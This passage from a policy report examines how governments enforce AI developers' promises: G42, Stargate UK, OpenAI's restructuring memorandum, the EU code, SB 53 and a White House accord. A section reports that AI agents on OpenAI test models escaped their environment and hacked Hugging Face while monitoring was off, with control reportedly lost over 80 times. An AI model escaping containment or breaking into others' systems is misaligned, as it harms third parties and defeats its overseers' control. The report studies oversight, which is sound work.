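An expiry date alone would serve the first two purposes. The demand about nationality fits the third better, though officials might also believe that American ownership is the surest way to keep China out. The clause may also have a less hostile purpose, which is to hold G42 to an offer it had made. Hindustan Times reported that in the months before the rule, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become an American company. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, but in November G42 told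 EnterpriseAM only that it would comply with all requirements and had no further comment on its corporate plans.

A sale would damage part of G42's business. It offers governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa what it calls sovereign AI, meaning they can use its computers while keeping legal and political control of what runs on them. American law enforcement with a warrant can obtain an American company's data wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of these data centres. G42 would therefore lose some of its customers to keep its supply of chips. If it decides to sell, it should make the sale conditional on a notice from the department that extends its approval without an expiry date. The department could still amend the rule later,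 but G42 would at least have received the extension in return for the sale.

### Stargate UK

Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI mentions AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants to speed up the building of data centres. That September OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company, announced Stargate UK. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models, in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 later. Offtake means buying what a facility produces, in this case computing capacity, so OpenAI could keep a promise to explore it without buying any.

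The announcement named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England. The first quarter of 2026 ended without the chips, and nobody had applied for planning permission or begun to build data centre capacity there. On 9 April OpenAI said it was pausing the project and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*.

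The energy explanation is credible. British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in Europe, and developers wait years for a connection to the grid. In October 2026 Microsoft left another Nscale data centre, at Loughton in Essex, after grid problems delayed it until the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced Stargate UK, so the price alone does not explain why it changed its mind.

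Regulation had changed more recently. The government had first planned to let AI developers train models on copyrighted work, but musicians and other artists strongly opposed this. In late March it adopted a temporary position that did not give developers open access to such work, and OpenAI paused the project about two weeks later. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame regulation, because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems.

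OpenAI also had its own reasons for the pause. According to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*, it was dropping plans to expand its main data centre in Texas and had shut down its video app. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, thought the company was reducing its risks before selling shares to the public, and that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for clearer support. If so, OpenAI was using the suspended investment to bargain for better terms, but it had little leverage because Britain had spent so little on the project.

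The government may share the blame for the project's weakness. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not visited Cobalt Park before announcing the plan (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026). 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, cites people familiar with the preparations who said that officials had hurriedly brought Nscale and OpenAI together before Trump's state visit because the government wanted a big announcement. Of the £30 billion in potential investment that the government advertised, £20 billion was hypothetical. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to the area. When asked about a visit, OpenAI repeated its April statement.

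These accounts come from unnamed sources with an interest in shifting the blame, but they fit the wording of the announcement. A government that needs something to announce by a fixed date is in a weak position to insist on a firm order for chips.

Britain had given the project political support and growth zone status, which it announced during Trump's visit. The published accounts mention no subsidy to OpenAI and no condition that would have ended the status if OpenAI did not build. The lack of such a condition did little harm, since the zone can serve other companies. A more useful condition would have tied OpenAI's standing as a government partner to progress on the site. OpenAI paused the project, which required a large investment, but kept its agreement to bring its models into public services, which could win it a large customer. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure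 project* quotes the company as saying it was still "delivering on the commitments under our MOU".

OpenAI has not formally cancelled Stargate UK. In April, City AM reported that talks with its partners were continuing, and the statement it repeated in July still left open a restart. By October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) counted it among the abandoned pledges.

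### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during the same state visit. It was a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy, and it included the undertaking on cooperation between AISI and CAISI. American companies, including OpenAI, announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it.

In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, the official responsible and head of the White House science and technology office, publicly confirmed reports that Washington had suspended the deal. He wrote on X that Britain must first make "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. US officials wanted Britain to relax its rules on food and industrial goods, a complaint that had little to do with AI. Britain had agreed to admit 13,000 tonnes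 of American beef a year without tariffs but had not accepted American food standards, according to Liberal.gr's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting.

British officials answered that they looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible". They had no contract to enforce, and an angry reply would have endangered the wider trade talks. In February 2026 the two sides tentatively restarted work on civil nuclear power and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were not advancing, according to RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), which cites the same Financial Times report. In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial.

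By then the Americans were pressing Britain over its digital services tax, which takes 2% of what large companies earn from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The Trump administration threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes and warned that this was "not a bluff". *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that Britain then signalled it might reconsider. According to a Politico account that Kirkwood cites, ministers were thinking of replacing the tax with an international scheme once one existed, not scrapping it. The United States also objects to Britain's online safety rules, and talks on both the rules and the tax had stalled.

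British officials had tried to prevent such a dispute. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, diplomats assured the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This informal promise about future regulation did not stop the pressure over the tax.

The suspension illustrates the risk of linking unrelated subjects. Britain could have done everything the memorandum asked on AI and still lost the AI cooperation over food standards. It is hard to call this hold-up, because Britain had not built anything that would lose its value without the Tech Prosperity Deal. The threat of tariffs would also have worked equally well if the two countries had never signed the deal.

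### Who could afford to stop

| | The United States and the Emirates | OpenAI and Britain | The United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | G42, by leaving its Chinese suppliers | Britain, with its backing and growth zone status | Both signed at once, and Britain made a separate concession on beef |
| What the disappointed side could not recover | Scrapped equipment, sold investments, support in the war | Officials' time and some credibility | Very little, unless it gives up the tax |
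| Its alternatives | Chinese chips, at the cost of its American ties | Other developers, if they can get power | A partnership with the EU |
| What the withdrawing side would lose | Emirati money and military cooperation | A possible British site | Some influence over British technology policy |
| Position in late 2026 | Approval until April 2027 | Paused | Partly resumed, without visible progress on AI |

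In the Emirati case, withdrawal is still only a possibility. Of the parties in the table, G42 took the biggest risk and has received the most. Its break with Huawei was valuable to the United States because it removed a Chinese supplier from a company that wanted American technology, and the Emirates could then add money, bases and military help. The order in which the parties moved therefore doesn't explain the result by itself. Under Telser's rule, Washington continues the arrangement because it expects to gain more from the next round than from stopping.

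OpenAI had much less to gain from continuing in Britain. It already had projects in the United States and Norway, and the British government kept working with it after the pause. Britain could have stopped cooperating, but it would have risked losing OpenAI's models for public services and its frontier models for testing, all over a data centre that nobody had started to build.

Britain has looked for other partners but has not found an equivalent supplier. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the European Union modelled on the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The EU could share research and standards, but it too buys most of its advanced AI chips from American companies. Britain is better placed than G42 because it has scrapped nothing. It can offer the growth zone to another developer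 immediately, although that developer will face the same electricity costs.

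## Promises a public authority can enforce: OpenAI's restructuring and the EU code of practice

Britain could not hold OpenAI to Stargate UK because the company had promised it nothing definite. But in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring only after the company had made written commitments. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers and California's AI safety law, SB 53, each connect a company's own promises to a statute, so an authority can seek fines without first negotiating an agreement.

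### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later controlled a for-profit business, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the two. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, the nonprofit would have become a philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

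The attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. At their prompting, OpenAI changed its plan. Under the new plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and the nonprofit would keep control of it.

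Bonta's office and OpenAI then signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, on largely the same conditions. The memorandum's main terms are as follows.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares |
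| Safety decisions | The company's charter tells directors to consider only the mission on safety and security, and not shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays with the nonprofit, has an effective right of approval over the company's safety-related actions, and can halt a model's release |
| Independence | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and a second director will do the same within a year |
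| Resources | The company gives the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, without charge |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter |
| Notice | The nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its special shares' rights, or a headquarters outside California |

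The term on resources is an access commitment, though it benefits the nonprofit, not the state. Some other terms are loose. For example, OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, and its promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. Bonta nevertheless listed the headquarters promise among his main achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025).

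### Binding terms without a penalty

California's memorandum has the same title as Britain's agreements with developers but much more legal force. Its signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind their parties, and both sides agreed to settle disputes in the San Francisco Superior Court. It has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask the court for a remedy. That would most likely be an order to comply with the memorandum, because California would struggle to prove a financial loss. Bonta also keeps his ordinary powers over charities, since the document reserves all his rights.

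A court could easily enforce the precise terms, because it can check whether the nonprofit has a second independent director or whether the company has published a report. The promise that critics value most, that directors will consider only the mission when they decide on safety, is harder to enforce. On a close reading, OpenAI agreed that the company's charter would contain this rule, and the charter does. To show that directors had ignored the rule, Bonta would need evidence of what they had weighed. Employees also make many safety decisions that never reach the board.

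The notice term gives Bonta 21 days to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and ask a judge to stop a transaction, but the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to wait for his approval. It also lets the nonprofit's board give up the special shares, which would end the nonprofit's control. That would probably count as a change of control and require notice, but Bonta would need legal grounds to stop it.

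The memorandum names no enforcer besides its two parties. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed in a federal lawsuit that the company had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. OpenAI replied that he was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*). A jury decided that he had sued too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether someone who had relied on the mission could enforce it. For most people, the practical option is to complain to the attorneys general.

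### Leverage before and after approval

Until October 2025, the two states could put pressure on OpenAI simply by withholding their assurance. Without it, investors had to worry that an attorney general would sue and that a court would restructure the company after they had invested. Jennings encouraged that worry when she said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The best evidence of the states' leverage is that OpenAI set out to end the nonprofit's control but ended up promising to preserve it.

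The states approved OpenAI's restructuring in a single step, but OpenAI's duties continue indefinitely. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A judge would hesitate to undo a restructuring that so many investors had relied on. The states would have kept more leverage if their approval, like G42's approval for chips, expired unless the company kept its promises. But few investors would have paid as much for a company whose legal structure might lapse.

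Bonta still has a narrower argument. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If OpenAI did leave any out, he could argue that the condition for his promise had failed. In 2026 the campaign EyesOnOpenAI asked him to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details about a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the memorandum's first year, values that contract at $20 billion and dates it about two months after the signing. It also says that OpenAI's chief executive, its president and one of its directors personally held shares in Cerebras. However, the campaign's request for an investigation is not evidence of concealment, and the contract may not have existed in any form when Bonta gave his approval.

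OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public gives the states another chance to use their leverage over the company. OpenAI expects to list in 2027 or sooner, and it will not want to tell potential buyers about a dispute with its charity regulator. Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, reports that a coalition has asked Bonta to value the nonprofit's assets independently before the listing and to check whether OpenAI's compliance with the memorandum protects them. The states' leverage will shrink after the sale, as it did after the restructuring.

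### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Critics found the terms weak from the start. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) summed up their view with the phrase "full of holes". *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025) stresses that the states let OpenAI remove the caps on its investors' profits. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

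Later testimony weakens Weissman's claim. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, told the court in Musk's case that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Kolter is an insider, and he gave no details of the models or the reasons for the delays. Still, his testimony suggests that the committee has some real authority over releases.

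In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance term by term. It found no clear breach but rated three terms "potentially noncompliant": the rule on safety decisions, the supply of resources and the independence of the company's directors. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His testimony supports the critics more than any gap in the text does, because it is a strange way to describe a nonprofit that has the power to halt releases.

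The appointment of the second independent director shows what a precise term can achieve. OpenAI had not named anyone when Not For Private Gain did its review. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the "bare minimum", since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. But OpenAI had agreed to appoint only one more independent director, so the criticism applies to the terms Bonta accepted in 2025.

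### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI's tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

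Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company on 16 November.

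The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company obstructed his investigation, and Johnson (2026) treats this as one of its central claims in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

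Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested either side's account.

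Bonta filed in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but the title of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the same two claims. These laws let him seek civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide, and he can prove that OpenAI endangered or misled people without proving what its directors had in mind. He could have brought these claims even if OpenAI had never signed the memorandum. The memorandum also promised him regular meetings and "timely information", but he relied on subpoenas for the information he wanted.

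The deception claim gives some force to promises that OpenAI made to the public rather than to a specific party. The complaint alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. A developer can abandon a voluntary policy, but a state can sue it for continuing to tell customers that it follows the policy.

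### What signatories promise under the EU code

In the European Union, developers' promises are based on the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published that July, describes ways to meet those duties in detail. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category.

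Signatories agree to keep documentation about their models and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Those that make systemic-risk models also send the office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the European market, a report on its risks and safeguards. They also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, with the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach due within five days.

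The code is more definite about outside testing than the Seoul pledges, which let each company decide how outsiders would take part. A signatory agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model before launch, with enough access and time. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It also agrees to give outside researchers free access after launch to look for new risks. But the signatory chooses the pre-launch evaluators, and it does not promise the AI Office its own early access.

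In return, a signatory gets a simpler way to prove that it obeys the law. The Commission focuses on whether the company follows the code, and has to take the company's commitments into account if it sets a fine. The code does not give immunity, and a signatory that fails to follow it can still be fined for breaching the Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The second objection has some basis, since the code's terms on outside evaluators are much more specific than the Act's, but a company gains little legal certainty by designing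 its own method of compliance instead.

### If a signatory leaves

The developer of a frontier model can sign the code and later withdraw without breaking the law, because the Act does not require anyone to sign. The developer must still document its model, inform businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not expressly require outside evaluators for every such model, so their access is the promise most at risk when a signatory withdraws.

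A developer that leaves the code has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act. It might submit its own safety framework and explain how each measure compares with the code's. The Commission has warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information, because it knows less about how they work. For a company with good safeguards, this extra paperwork and uncertainty is the main immediate disadvantage of leaving.

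If the Commission has doubts, Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information by a set date. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refused access to evaluators under the code might therefore still have to grant it to the Commission's evaluators.

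The Commission can next take corrective measures under Article 93. It can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. The two sides may talk first, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A company that leaves a voluntary code could therefore end up legally bound to a similar commitment.

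The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

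In Han and colleagues' model, a developer can avoid the sanction by not joining the agreement. Under the Act, however, Meta faces the same maximum fine as the companies that signed the code, even though it did not sign. Companies therefore have less to gain from refusing to sign, and the Commission can act without every company's consent.

The Commission gained its power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held the power for four months, which is long enough for first information requests and replies, but hardly for a contested evaluation followed by a fine. An information request also doesn't necessarily mean that the Commission suspects a breach. The better test will come when a developer refuses to answer a request, or when the Commission asks for access that the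 developer doesn't want to give.

The Act's duties generally apply only when a developer places a model on the European market. The AI Office therefore has little basis for demanding to test a model that its developer keeps in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

### SB 53 and the company's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide more of what they promise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made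 in good faith.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. That is small for a company that can raise $122 billion in a few months, unless a court counts many separate violations. An official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the penalty by damaging its reputation, especially before it sells shares to the public.

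A developer can reduce its exposure to enforcement by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older, voluntary policy. Under the older policy, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate its models and test its safeguards, whereas under the new one it only "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly concerns models it releases. That difference matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models in testing.

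OpenAI could reply that a legal document should contain only commitments the company is sure it can keep, and that the Preparedness Framework still applies. Both points are reasonable, but the firmer promise of outside testing is still in the document with weaker legal backing. A developer can also revise its SB 53 framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A developer therefore risks punishment more by quietly departing from its promise than by openly withdrawing it.

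Writing one framework for two authorities makes withdrawal harder, though neither authority planned this. If OpenAI left the EU code, it would still have to follow the same framework in California until it changed the text. A change made to satisfy one authority could also prompt questions from the other.

The first public controversy over SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. Bonta's November suit against the company is much larger, but neither the title of the complaint nor the press reports on it mention a claim under SB 53. He may have preferred unfair competition and nuisance law because they are older and broader, and because they do not require him to show that OpenAI broke a framework it wrote itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges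 it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office considers the full extent of the problem still unknown, so further claims are possible.

SB 53 may be strengthened or weakened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits and controls for shutting models down, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI's critics note that the company's own reforms remain voluntary in the meantime. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but Congress could override SB 53. If it did, Bonta would still have his memorandum with OpenAI, which does not depend on that law.

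## The White House accord of September 2026

California and the European Union can seek fines when a developer breaks certain promises, but the US federal government settled for a voluntary document. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to adopt "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Trump published it on his social network, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

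The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven companies to make the 2023 pledges.

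### Four layers

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" from each company. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text.

The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do, and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents over the summer.

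The second layer is an internal team that the company empowers to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that separately assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks have long used a similar structure, but a bank's auditors work to standards that someone else wrote. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI's monitoring tools worked as designed might have passed them, even though they were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The clause on hacking is stricter because it specifies a result. An auditor could fail a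 company whose models had broken into someone else's systems, even if its monitoring had followed the plan.

The accord also does not define "independent" for either the auditor or the committee. A firm that earns most of its income from other business with a developer could arguably qualify as an independent auditor.

### What the text leaves out

Trump signed the accord, but the text quoted by The Tribune and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contains no government promises. It does not require him to test models, share intelligence, protect auditors' findings or refrain from regulating. It sets no deadlines and does not require companies to publish audits or name their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor appointed by the government or choose a testing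 method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

The accord also has no procedure for leaving or for complaints, no end date and no notice period, so a signatory could withdraw by doing nothing. OpenAI's memorandum with California was also negotiated, but it is much stricter, and neither side can end it alone.

The pledge is firmer than those of 2023 because, unlike them, it does not lapse when regulation arrives. The signatories write that the measures may eventually belong in law, but that "regardless of whether this is required of companies" they "are committed to doing this". A company that stopped could therefore not easily blame the government. Trump described the pledge as "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

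### Was it an exchange?

Some commentators describe the accord as a trade. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) speaks of a "bargain" and calls the accord a path towards self-regulation. Duball treats it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on.

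On that reading, the companies promised controls and audits, and in return Trump would continue to resist new rules. The companies plausibly did benefit, and they could also tell worried customers that they were acting together. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. But Trump had opposed new rules before anyone signed, so it is hard to show that the companies' promises secured his continued opposition.

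If there was a bargain, the government's half is unwritten and easy to take back. Congress could legislate next year, and the companies would have no ground for complaint under the accord, which raises the possibility of new laws. The accord doesn't bind the states either, and California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after it was reached.

### The December milestones

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The White House then issued a statement on what the companies had agreed to do. CNA and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, both quote the statement.

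| Step | Wording | Date | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 | A team with the job of checking controls |
| Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 | Any published roadmap with dates |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | "committed" | 31 January 2027 | Standards in force, however low |
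| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim to" | 31 January 2027 | A meeting, or a real attempt to hold one |

"Agreed" and "committed" both describe a result that the company has to deliver by the date, while "will aim to" describes only an effort. "Committed" sounds weightier than "agreed", but nothing suggests that it carries more legal force here. It is odd that the board review got the softest wording, since a company has more control over its directors' calendar than over negotiations with an outside auditor.

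The order of the steps is also awkward because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first it will have only each company's own plans to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards take effect. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they stressed that standards are needed for auditing such controls. A first review in January could therefore confirm that the layers exist, but it is unlikely to show that they work.

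All of this wording comes from the White House. The accounts of the meeting do not mention any document the companies signed or anything the government promised in return. This matters if a company later misses a date, because liability for misleading statements depends mainly on what the company itself told people.

### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's match

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord requires. In a September essay that called for slower AI development, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

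The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm, which showed that an evaluator could be called "independent" despite having business ties to the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

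Anthropic's next step fits its pledge better. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, explains the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. No other evaluator has this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of three tiers, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's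 permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. This comparison somewhat overstates the arrangement's strength, because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research is to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
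- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, was only preliminarily agreed.
- Transluce is to review OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is to study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

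These organisations get a lot of sensitive material, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a conclusion merely because it is embarrassing. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

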